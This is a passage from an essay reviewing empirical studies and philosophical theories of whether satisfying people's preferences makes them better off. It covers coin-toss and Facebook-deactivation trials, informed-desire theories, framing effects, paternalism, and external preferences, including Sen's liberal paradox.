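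Shapiro did find that cash made recipients feel more autonomous and respected than the programmes did. *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2022) compared cash with job training for underemployed young adults in Rwanda. After three and a half years, training had improved their productive use of time, while cash had increased their savings, livestock and subjective well-being. Cash lets people pursue their own preferences but also makes them richer, and comparing it with training cannot show how much of the gain in well-being came from each of these effects.

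### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) used volunteers' coin tosses to study how people feel after changes such as leaving a job or a partner, which a researcher cannot order them to make. For about a year from January 2013, Levitt ran a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant leaving things as they were. He surveyed them, and in some cases a friend or relative, two and six months later. His analysis covered 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship.

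In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) reported that two months after the toss, 63 percent of respondents had followed the coin, compared with the 50 percent he would expect if everyone ignored it. For important decisions, the figure was 56 percent. Heads therefore made someone about 12 percentage points more likely to make an important change.

This random push allowed Levitt to estimate what the changes did to people's happiness. He could not just compare those who changed with those who didn't, because they might differ in other ways. But people who got heads and people who got tails should be alike on average, so he could attribute any later difference in happiness to the extra changes that heads had caused:

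Effect of a change = difference in happiness between heads and tails / difference in the share who changed

For example, if people who got heads were 0.12 points happier on a ten-point scale and 12 percentage points more likely to have changed, each extra change would have added 0.12 / 0.12 = 1 point on average. This calculation works only if the coin affects happiness solely through the decision. If a man feels like a coward because he got heads and stayed in his job, the estimate will be wrong.

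On important decisions, people assigned to change by the coin toss were happier six months later. Levitt argues that people torn between two options should on average do equally well with either, so this result suggests they had been too reluctant to change. Their hesitation was a poor guide to what would make them happy, which counts against trusting preferences as evidence in close decisions like these.

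The people who got heads were also more likely to say that they had decided correctly and would do the same again. This matters for the constitutive view because the change was better judged by a preference as well as by a measure of happiness. But that preference came after the change, and someone who has left a marriage has reasons to convince herself that she was right.

Levitt collected 13,935 completed surveys at two months but only 8,159 at six. If people whose changes went badly were less willing to reply, the benefit would look larger than it was. He recruited many participants through his own podcast and blog and describes them as far from representative. They were also undecided enough to toss a coin. He points out that divorce could be devastating for most married people and still be right for someone on the verge of leaving. His results therefore give a helper no reason to override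 a firmly held preference.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Studies of clicks suggest that people who use a service heavily do not necessarily want what it gives them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether the value people place on such a service, even when they have thought about it, matches how it makes them feel. They asked more than 2,700 American Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. They then had a random subset deactivate, and checked that those users did.

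Participants who deactivated Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the trial, they still used Facebook less than the other participants.

A user who demands $100 to give up Facebook for a month apparently believes that the month would be worse without it. Many participants may have been wrong about how they would feel. A month without Facebook seems to have changed their minds a little, since the payment they demanded for deactivating fell by 14 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. But if mistaken predictions were the whole explanation, the payment should have fallen much further. In an earlier summary of the trial, Allcott and colleagues concluded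 that even the lower valuations implied a substantial benefit to users.

People may value Facebook for things other than happiness, such as keeping up with the news, which was harder for them without it. They may also not have noticed that they felt better, or may have attributed this to something else. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations. It also covers only one month, just before an election, when most of the participants' friends were presumably still on Facebook. If a whole group of friends left together, they might find it easier to keep in touch in other ways.

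### Choosing what one expects to make one less happy

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how happy people expected to be. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) gave survey respondents pairs of imaginary options and asked which they thought they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One scenario, described in an appendix, offered a job paying $80,000 a year that left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or one paying $140,000 with unusual working hours.

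Respondents usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, and the exceptions followed a pattern. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and families' happiness helped explain their choices, even after Benjamin and colleagues controlled for expected happiness.

Errors in forecasting one's own feelings cannot explain these reversals. If a woman says she would take the $140,000 job even though the other job would make her happier, her forecast may be wrong, but she is not choosing the better-paid job because she thinks it will make her happier. She appears to want something else more than happiness. The survey can't show whether she would really take the job, or how happy she would be in it. Some respondents may also have matched their two answers to seem consistent, in which case real choices would diverge from expected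 happiness more often than these answers did.

People may choose something that makes them less happy because they mispredicted how they would feel, or because they predicted it correctly and cared more about something else. Levitt, and separately Allcott and colleagues, measured how people felt after a change but could not fully separate these two causes. Benjamin and colleagues found evidence of the second cause but did not measure anyone's actual feelings. A trial could measure both causes by recording what people chose, how happy they expected to be and how happy they became.

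The distinction affects what a helper should do. Suppose a friend is about to accept the $140,000 job because he thinks he will get used to the hours. If people who have done such work say they never got used to them, telling him this may change his mind, and on both the evidential and the constitutive views the helper has a reason to tell him. If he already expects to be tired and miserable but wants the money to send his sister to college, the same information will not change his mind. A helper who talks him out of the job to make him happier would be acting on a hedonist view of well-being instead of his own preferences.

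## Mistaken, uninformed and inconsistent preferences

People sometimes want a thing only because they don't know what it will do to them. In an example from Heathwood, someone badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would be bad for him, but on the simplest constitutive view, satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it. Counting only the things people want for their own sake does not solve the problem, because he wants the pie for its own sake.

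### Two answers to the cherry pie

Most desire theorists respond by changing which desires count. According to what Heathwood calls the informed desire theory, people benefit from getting what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, except facts about what is good. They must appreciate the facts vividly because a man can know about his allergy without picturing a night in hospital. The theory excludes facts about what is good because, as Sarch points out, it would explain little if the informed person first had to know the true theory of well-being. If the man understood what the cherries would do to him, he would probably stop wanting the pie, so on this theory he would gain nothing by eating it.

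Heathwood himself counts the actual desire, but also counts the other desires that satisfying it would frustrate. Suppose the man wants the pie with a strength of 5, wants not to be sick with a strength of 9, and wants to go hiking tomorrow with a strength of 4. If he eats the pie, he satisfies a desire of strength 5 and frustrates desires with a combined strength of 13. He is therefore worse off all things considered, even though getting the pie was good for him in itself. Heathwood finds this plausible because, apart from its effects, eating a pie one craves does seem good.

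Both answers imply that the man should not eat the pie, but the informed desire theory relies on a guess about his psychology. He might learn everything about his allergy and still crave the pie as much as ever. A defender of the theory would then have to weigh that craving against his other desires, as Heathwood does. Heathwood's answer works less well when someone never suffers the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a man wants a faith healer's mission to succeed, and dies without learning that the healer was a fraud. If he also wanted not to be taken in, the fraud frustrated that desire. If he had no such desire, Heathwood's approach implies that the mission's success was simply good for him.

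### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of the constitutive view by which preferences they count. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have when they choose. Informed preferences are the ones they can form with accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. By these definitions, Heathwood's "informed desire theory" counts ideal preferences, because it requires all the facts.

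Suppose a man prefers a ground-floor flat to one on the fourth floor because it is cheaper, and does not know that a nightclub is about to open next door. His actual preference is for the ground floor. If a neighbour tells him about the club and he changes his mind after thinking it over, his informed preference is for the fourth floor. Nobody can find out his ideal preference, because it depends on everything that would follow from living in either flat, including whom he would meet.

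Informed and ideal preferences must also be reasonably consistent, for instance by being transitive. Someone who knows all about three flats may still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Consistency is not enough without information, because a consistent preference can rest on a mistake. Preferences that meet both conditions can still include a wish to hurt someone, or reflect hardship that has led a person to want less, but these are separate problems.

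Fumagalli thinks actual preferences are too often mistaken or inconsistent to constitute welfare, and he calls the view that ideal preferences constitute it "untenable". He defends informed preferences, and allows the amount of information and consistency they require to vary with the person and the choice. A helper can therefore discover informed preferences, but someone has to decide when the man knows enough about the flats. Fumagalli accepts that working out informed preferences usually depends on value judgements about welfare. He thinks this is because the concept of welfare is partly evaluative, whichever theory one holds.

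### The trouble with an ideal self

The philosopher James Griffin used caviar to illustrate a problem with theories that count the preferences of an idealised person. If he fully appreciated how caviar tastes to people who have learned to like it, he might want some. But he has not learned to like it, so giving him caviar now would not benefit him, although a theory that counts his ideal preferences implies that it would. Heathwood notes that such a theory also seems to abandon Railton's internalism, which helped to motivate the desire theory.

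Railton and others avoid this result by treating the idealised person as an advisor. On an ideal advisor theory, what is good for Griffin is whatever his fully informed self would want his actual self to have. The informed Griffin may love caviar and still not want the actual Griffin to have to eat it. Fumagalli likewise interprets informed preferences as what a person would want for his actual self if he were better informed.

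But an adviser who knows everything may not be kind. Heathwood imagines Griffin's ideal adviser feeling only disdain for someone so ignorant, and thinking, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". The theory would then imply that being shot is good for Griffin. A theorist could rule this out by stipulating that the adviser wants only to advance Griffin's well-being. But that would make the theory circular, because it would define what is good for Griffin as whatever someone who wants what is good for Griffin would want him to have.

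A theorist might try to avoid the circle by asking what the adviser would want if he were about to lose his knowledge and become the ordinary Griffin again, since he would then have a selfish reason to be kind. But Heathwood's snob is already thinking about that possibility when he asks to be shot. If the theorist replies that nobody who cared about his own interests would think that way, the theory again depends on an unexplained idea of a person's interests.

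Other critics doubt that full information would produce a good judge. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the appeal of a bird's-eye view from which people could see what each of their possible lives would be like. She argues that an actual person might not recognise judgements made from this view as authoritative. If a shy man learned that a version of himself who knew what it was like to be a monk, a politician and a drummer would want him to join a band, he could reasonably ask why that person's opinion should settle anything for him. Loeb (1995) makes a similar objection, which also applies to ideal advisers. The informed person would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how even his wishes for the actual person could determine what is good for that person.

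Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that such accounts are unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that the limitations full information would remove help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. For example, a woman who has spent her life in one village may love its harvest supper partly because she has never known anything grander. An adviser who knew what it was like to live every life open to her, including lives full of banquets, might be unable to see what the supper means to her.

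These objections are strongest when the adviser is very different from the person advised. They are weak against telling a man about a nightclub, because hearing about it changes him little. This supports Fumagalli's choice of informed over ideal preferences, at least where a few facts can correct the mistake.

### Choices that vary with framing

People sometimes choose inconsistently without being wrong about any fact. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and each of a range of amounts of money. Others were given a mug and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same amounts. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, but the median valuation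 was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Losing a mug seems to matter more to people than gaining one. This explains the gap but does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to rely only on the parts of people's behaviour that do not change with the framing. Their criterion is roughly as follows:

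x is better than y for a person if, in every choice situation that counts and offers both, the person never chooses y.

A choice situation consists of a set of options and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the wording of the question or the time of day. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the two by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A red car is still red if an official picks it for the person, so colour is part of the option. The feeling of selling something is not part of the option, because it comes from the act of choosing and an official who decides for the person cannot preserve it.

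Suppose a student would sell her mug for $7 or more, but if she did not own one, she would choose $3 or more over a mug.

| Amount of money | If she already owns the mug | If she is choosing between the two | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Keeps the mug | Takes the mug | The mug is better |
| $5 | Keeps the mug | Takes the money | None |
| $10 | Sells the mug | Takes the money | The money is better |

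A university deciding how to welcome her should give her a mug rather than $2, and $10 rather than a mug. If the alternative is $5, the criterion doesn't determine which to give. Fumagalli considers even this incomplete ranking useful because it shows that the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can also rank some options while leaving others unranked. They describe a man who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes no jam when there are thirty. He never takes another flavour when he could have strawberry, so the criterion ranks strawberry as better for him than the others. But it cannot rank strawberry against taking no jam, because he has chosen each when the other was available.

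The criterion never ranks options in a circle, even if the person's own choices do, provided that she would choose something from any finite set of options. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa above tea. If someone offered her all three, the presence of tea would rule out coffee, coffee would rule out cocoa, and cocoa would rule out tea. She would then choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption, so the three rankings cannot all be correct.

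Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their criterion ranks more options than any other that never overrules a choice. If a person chooses something in a situation that counts, the criterion never ranks another available option above it. But it ranks fewer options the more a person's choices conflict. Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" in its basic form.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks more options when it counts choices from fewer situations, and they would exclude situations where someone misunderstands the options. For example, American visitors to Britain are often hurt or killed because they look left before stepping into the road, when the traffic is coming from the right. A visitor who steps in front of a bus because she thinks the road is clear does not prefer being hit to waiting. Researchers can look for such misunderstandings by testing what people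 know about their options or asking whether they overlooked something. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used evidence from neuroscience to argue that drug-related cues disrupt an addict's ability to forecast rewards. They concluded that choices made away from those cues are a better guide to the addict's welfare.

When a man sets his alarm for six, intending to run, and then turns it off, it is harder to justify excluding either choice, because he knows the facts both times. Some people would trust the evening choice because he is not yet tempted to stay in bed, and others would trust the morning choice because he cannot feel how much he wants to sleep until then. Asking him which choice to trust would not settle the matter, since his answer could also depend on when he was asked. Bernheim and Rangel would let both choices count and accept that their criterion does not rank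 the two options.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Many economists want an answer in cases like these. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front, and Sunstein and Thaler want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". To work this out, she should consider what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

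Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, a term that comes from Hausman. Economists who take this approach treat inconsistent choices as the result of faulty reasoning and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. Hausman recommends something similar for cost-benefit analysis, but Infante and colleagues later acknowledged in *On the Econ within* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

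Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a mathematical form of purification for doctors treating unconscious patients. Suppose a patient has answered survey questions about risky treatments, but her answers are inconsistent. An analyst estimates how much extra weight she gives to losses and how far she distorts probabilities, then removes both effects. The remaining preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the doctor acts on them. The method assumes that her dislike of losses is an error rather than something she cares about.

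Infante and colleagues object that purification may leave no definite preference to find. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria display, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this information does not settle which is better overall, he makes no error by following his inclination and taking whatever is at the front, just as Joe does.

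If a perfectly rational person must have a definite ranking of cake and fruit, as an economist could insist, then SuperReasoner would have to make one up. The director could not know which ranking he would choose, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe already had. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification depends on an implausible picture of people, in which an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences is trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Some economists identify this agent with slow, reflective thinking, which psychologists distinguish from quick, automatic reactions. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the automatic kind, so there is no reason to assume that it has a complete set of preferences of its own.

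Fumagalli replies that defenders of informed preferences do not need to assume an inner agent, because their conditions concern whether preferences are accurate and consistent, not which mental process produced them. Fumagalli's example is Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which economists can apply to a record of choices without assuming that a consistent set of preferences lies behind them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification similarly, by distinguishing rational thought processes from rationally structured preferences.

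He also thinks critics exaggerate how inconsistent people are. If someone makes a few intransitive choices among many transitive ones, economists can often rely on the transitive ones. They can also use other evidence, such as eye-tracking data that show whether a shopper looked at all the options. In experiments, many people have been willing to revise their intransitive choices once they noticed them.

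The statistician Leonard Savage re-examined his own choices in this way after giving the usual inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles. He rewrote each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In both problems, the two gambles paid the same on 89 of the tickets, so he concluded that only the other 11 should affect his choice. This persuaded him to keep his axioms, although he still felt drawn to his original answers. Savage's case supports purification when people correct themselves. It gives less support to an analyst who corrects them without asking, since people disagree about which answer is rational, as Slovic and Tversky found.

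Fumagalli successfully rebuts the charge that informed preferences require an inner agent, but his reply does not help the cafeteria director. He can accept that some informed preferences are incomplete and that the mug is worth anything from $3 to $7. Sunstein and Thaler need a definite answer about whether cake or fruit is better, because they want the director to arrange the food according to the customers' own judgement. If customers have no settled judgement, she has to use her own.

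### When overriding a choice serves the person

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for that person's own good. A host who knows about the cherry allergy can usually avoid paternalism by telling her guest. But if he already has the fork at his lips, she can snatch it away and still serve his preferences, since he doesn't want to get ill and would have stopped if he had known. The same is true of pulling a visitor out of the path of a bus.

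If the guest hears about the allergy, thinks it over and decides the pie is worth it, taking his plate away is much harder to justify. The host could argue, as Heathwood's approach allows, that the pie would frustrate more of his desires than it satisfied. But she would be relying on her own estimate of how much he will mind being ill, which differs from his. Even if hers is more accurate, respect for his autonomy is a reason to let him eat.

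A helper can sometimes identify a mistake without deciding between a person's conflicting preferences. Infante and colleagues give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. When tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is safe to assume they would rather pay less for the same energy, so moving them to a cheaper tariff would give them what they want.

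The cafeteria customers know what cake and fruit are, so they are not making this kind of mistake when they choose differently because the display has changed. A director who puts the fruit at the front because it is healthier may have a good reason, but she is acting on her own view of how much health matters. Infante and colleagues compare this to a parent limiting how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is not correcting a mistake. She thinks she knows better than the child, and with a two-year-old she is probably right. When someone makes a similar judgement about adults, describing it as correcting their mistakes can make it look less paternalistic than it is.

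Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish persuading people with reasons from exploiting flaws in how they decide. A sign that lists the calories in the cake gives customers a reason they can accept or reject. Moving the cake to the back makes them less likely to choose it, whether or not they care about calories. The director can also learn more about customers' preferences by using the sign, since anyone who reads it and still takes the cake probably does not want it merely out of ignorance.

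Some people cannot use information in this way. Bernheim and Rangel accept that young children and people with dementia may make too few reliable choices to guide a helper. They suggest looking at the choices of otherwise similar people with unimpaired judgement, particularly those who make the same choices in situations that both groups can understand. This at least gives a carer something to go by other than her own tastes. But the more someone's condition has changed what she enjoys, the less other people's choices are likely to reveal about what she would want.

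The cafeteria director might try to avoid imposing her own view by asking customers in advance which food they want at the front. But their answers could depend on when she asks, so she could still get more votes for fruit by asking after lunch. In a 1998 study that Infante and colleagues describe, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

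## Preferences about other people and distant events

People care about many things outside their own lives. A man may want a famine on another continent to end, his heirs to keep the family shop open, and his neighbour to give up dancing. Whether he benefits from getting what he wants is a separate question from whether his preference should count in a decision that affects other people. The end of the famine may do nothing for his well-being, yet he could reasonably expect his vote on foreign aid to count. He might be delighted if his neighbour stopped dancing, but his pleasure is a poor reason to stop her.

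### The stranger who recovers

Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the simplest constitutive view, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit found this implausible, although Heathwood notes that some philosophers accept it.

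Events after a person's death raise the same problem. Suppose a woman wants her heirs to keep her bookshop open, and they do. The philosopher Mark Overvold found it hard to see how anything that happens after a person ceases to exist could be in that person's interest. It is also unclear when she would benefit. One answer, which Heathwood credits to Dale Dorsey, is that she benefits retroactively, at the time she had the desire. The heirs would then make her past life better than it would otherwise have been.

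People often carry out the wishes of the dead, but Heathwood doubts it is obvious that they do so for the dead person's benefit. The heirs might keep the shop open because they promised to, or out of respect for her. They could have a duty to do this even if it does her no good.

### Only one's own life, or only what one experiences

Overvold proposed to count only preferences about one's own life. According to *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel, 1998), his test is that a preference bears on a person's well-being only if what she prefers could not happen at a given time unless she existed then. The stranger could recover whether or not Parfit existed, so by this test the recovery does not benefit Parfit.

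A wife's wish for her husband to be happy seems to pass this test, because nobody can have a husband without existing. Overvold therefore added that the person's own involvement must be the reason for the wish. The wife benefits from seeing or making her husband happy, but his happiness alone does not benefit her. Suppose her wish has a strength of 8, but would have a strength of 5 if she were never going to see him again. Only the difference of 3 counts towards her well-being.

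Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and it is hard to believe that a victory doesn't benefit them. Sobel objects that it also includes too much. A person who wants to keep her promises, however much doing so harms her, has a preference that involves her essentially, but most people would call it a moral commitment rather than self-interest.

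Heathwood has defended a different limit, which allows preferences about anything but counts them only when the person is aware of getting what she wanted. Parfit would then benefit if the stranger recovered and someone told him. The table compares the two limits with a version of the constitutive view that has no limit.

| Event | No limit | Only one's own life | Only what one is aware of |
|---|---|---|---|
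| The stranger recovers and Parfit never hears | Parfit is better off | No effect | No effect |
| The stranger recovers and Parfit hears | Parfit is better off | No effect | Parfit is better off |
| A fan watches her team win | She is better off | No effect | She is better off |
| Heirs keep a dead woman's shop open | She is better off | No effect | No effect |
| A man's wife has an affair that he never discovers | He is worse off | Probably worse off | No effect |

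The last case is the main objection to requiring awareness, because many people think the affair harms the husband even if it never affects anything he notices. Under Overvold's limit, the affair probably counts as a harm too, since the man's wish is for his wife not to betray *him*. Counting any preference that meets either condition would fit common opinion about all five cases. But it would still count the costly promise as a benefit, and it is hard to explain why well-being should depend on this mix of conditions.

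### Whether self-sacrifice is possible

Overvold had another reason for wanting a limit. He imagined a father who wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive college. The father's only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he deliberately ends his life in a way that looks accidental. His sons finish their education and live happily. The father has clearly sacrificed his own good for theirs, but Overvold argued that desire theories cannot say so:

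1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, informed and worse for the person than something else they could have done.
2. If the act is voluntary, it is what the person most wants to do.
3. If the person is also fully informed, desire theories imply that what they most want is best for them.
4. So, according to desire theories, nobody can sacrifice themselves.

In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) replies that step 3 is true of only one kind of desire theory, which ranks a person's possible lives by how much they want each. Another kind adds up the desires that each life would satisfy and subtracts those it would frustrate. Suppose the father's shorter life satisfies his desire about college, with a strength of 10, and frustrates desires with a total strength of 4 at the end, for a balance of 6. In the longer life, he never sends his sons to college and sometimes feels guilty,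 which frustrates desires with a total strength of 25, but over the decades he satisfies others with a total strength of 100, for a balance of 75. On this theory, the longer life would be much better for him, even though he prefers the shorter one.

Even a fully informed person may not prefer the life with the better balance. Heathwood gives the example of a good Samaritan who can have either a life of luxury that she would enjoy while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil that she would hate while everyone else flourishes. She may know exactly how each life would feel and still choose the toil.

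The father gives up years of future satisfaction, so Heathwood also considers a sacrifice that lasts only one evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays all evening, it seems that she wants to be there more than at the disco, and that staying is therefore best for her. Heathwood answers that the comparison must use the desires she would have had at the disco, such as wanting to keep dancing with her partner. These might have been stronger than any desire she has at the soup kitchen. If she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, Heathwood thinks it is not clear that she made a sacrifice.

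Heathwood's reply works, but it requires desire theorists to add up desires within a life, which implies that Parfit's addictive drug would make a life better. Ranking lives by people's preferences about them avoids that result but makes informed self-sacrifice impossible. Heathwood suggests that theorists could add up only desires for things a person finds genuinely appealing, which would leave out the addict's cravings.

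### What every filter leaves out

Sobel argues that however philosophers define well-being, the definition will leave out much that people rightly care about. Someone might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to her career. It is implausible that saving the forest would improve her own life more than the career boost would, so a good theory of well-being will exclude that preference. A rich person who votes for higher taxes on the rich may likewise be putting fairness above his own interests.

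Some preferences that aren't moral also have little to do with a person's own well-being. People care about their country, their religion or their department far more than they benefit from its success. Sobel adds that if he came to want the best for everyone named David, his preference would be neither moral nor closely connected to his own well-being. A utilitarian who counted only well-being would give it no weight. Such preferences are a difficulty for utilitarians who hope to exclude only moral preferences, on the grounds that they account for morality later, when they weigh everyone's well-being equally.

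Sobel compares this to a waiter whose customer orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health didn't matter, she says ice cream, and he brings it. He can truthfully say he served one of her preferences, but she never asked him to ignore the others.

Sobel's alternative is an "autonomy principle", which lets informed people choose which of their preferences others should weigh, knowing how the weighing will work. The woman could put her whole share of influence behind the rain forest. One difficulty, raised by the economist Amartya Sen, is that an idealist's readiness to give up everything for a cause does not make it acceptable for others to ignore his suffering. Sobel accepts this for basic needs such as food, but thinks others can ignore the idealist's desire for great coffee if he would rather they saved the forest.

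Sobel claims that taking the woman into account involves more than benefiting her. This gives a helper acting only for her a good reason to support the forest, even though nothing so far shows that saving it benefits her. When several people's preferences conflict, however, counting everything each of them cares about can produce unfair results.

### The theatre and the pool

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what one does or gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what other people do or get. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, he argued that people's right to equal consideration requires decision-makers to ignore external preferences, because including them would be double counting.

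Suppose a town with seven voters has money for a theatre or a swimming pool.

| Voters | What they want | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | To use a theatre | Theatre |
| 2 | To use a pool | Pool |
| 2 | The pool users to get their way | Pool |

The pool wins by four votes to three, although more people would use the theatre. This happens because each of the two swimmers has an admirer who also votes for the pool. If the town ignores external preferences, the theatre wins by three votes to two.

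External preferences can also work against people. If three residents wanted the pool, two wanted the theatre and two wanted only to see the swimmers lose, the theatre would win four votes to three because the swimmers were unpopular.

A critic can reply that nobody votes twice in either case, and that the town silences the admirers if it ignores how they vote. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the vote is for. If the town wants to know what its residents think it should build, it has no reason to leave the admirers out. If it wants to know which building would benefit residents more, their votes are misleading unless they too would benefit from the swimmers' success. Admirers who would share the swimmers' delight feel what Sen calls sympathy, and have something of their own at stake. Those who simply think that towns should support sport are acting from what he calls commitment,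 and may have nothing of their own at stake.

Counting external preferences can also penalise generous people. Sobel discusses Allan Gibbard's example of Desdemona and Iago, who are sharing a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if it would go to waste, but she thinks an even split is fair. An official who splits the difference between their preferences will give Iago three quarters. If Desdemona believes that morality requires such compromises, she will now prefer to take only a quarter. If the process repeats, her share falls to an eighth, then a sixteenth, and eventually almost nothing.

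If the official ignores Desdemona's preference for fairness, she and Iago each want the whole cake, and splitting the difference gives them half each, which is what she wanted in the first place. Sobel's autonomy principle could lead to the same result without the official excluding any preference. If Desdemona knew how the official would use her answer, she could ask for the whole cake and leave fairness to him.

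### Malice and the laundering of preferences

Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences as well as cruel ones, whereas John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only cruel ones. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he defined the good of society in terms of people's personal preferences, meaning those that guide their everyday behaviour, including their concern for family and friends. But he refused to count sadism, envy and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

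Without such an exclusion, a large enough crowd can outweigh any victim. Suppose 1,000 people each have a preference of strength 0.1 for watching a man be humiliated, and he has a preference of strength 50 for avoiding it. The preferences add up to 100 in favour of humiliating him and 50 against.

By 1988, according to Sobel, Harsanyi had followed Dworkin in excluding all external preferences, whether kind or unkind. He held that others have no moral obligation to satisfy these preferences, though he does not seem to have denied that people can benefit when others do so.

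In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering preferences". Sobel reports Goodin's argument that society should above all protect people's dignity and self-respect, and that giving official weight to mean motives offends both. This is a reason to exclude malice even when counting it would not change the outcome. A housing officer who weighs a family's need for a home against their neighbours' contempt insults the family even if she gives them the home. Goodin also thinks people launder their own preferences, because taking part in collective decisions leads them to turn only a few into political demands. But this does little to protect an unpopular family whose neighbours feel no shame about their contempt.

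This filtering is hard for a preference theorist to justify. Preference theories appeal partly because they let people decide for themselves what matters. A sadist may be well informed and consistent, so idealising his preferences need not remove his cruelty. The obvious reason to exclude those preferences is that cruelty is wrong. But many utilitarians hoped to define what is good without moral judgements, and then to define right action as whatever produces the most good. Sobel points out that anyone who filters out malice has made a moral judgement before adding anything up.

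Dworkin's case for excluding all external preferences rests on a moral principle, people's right to equal consideration. Excluding them all looks more neutral than excluding only the wicked ones, because nobody has to decide which those are, but it still depends on that principle. A preference theorist can therefore exclude malice, but cannot claim to be merely carrying out what people want.

### Sen's liberal paradox

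In 1970 Sen showed that preferences about other people's private choices can make individual freedom conflict with the Pareto principle. Under this principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option ranks higher for the group. In his example, two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of a novel notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
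| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more. Suppose each man's preference decides between him reading the book and nobody reading it, because what he reads is his own business.

1. Prude prefers nobody reading the book to reading it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
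2. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

The rankings form a circle, so whichever option a librarian picks, another ranks above it. As in Arrow's better-known theorem about combining preferences, the conditions seem modest separately but conflict together.

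Step 3 depends on what each man wants the other to read. If the librarian counts only what each man wants to read himself, Prude is content as long as he does not read the book, and Lewd wants to read it, so Lewd should have it and the circle disappears. But both men would still rather Prude read it, so the librarian has overridden a unanimous preference. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone, but enforcing that agreement would mean making Prude read a book he does not want to read, which is the kind of interference the freedom was supposed to prevent.

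### Should economists count social preferences?

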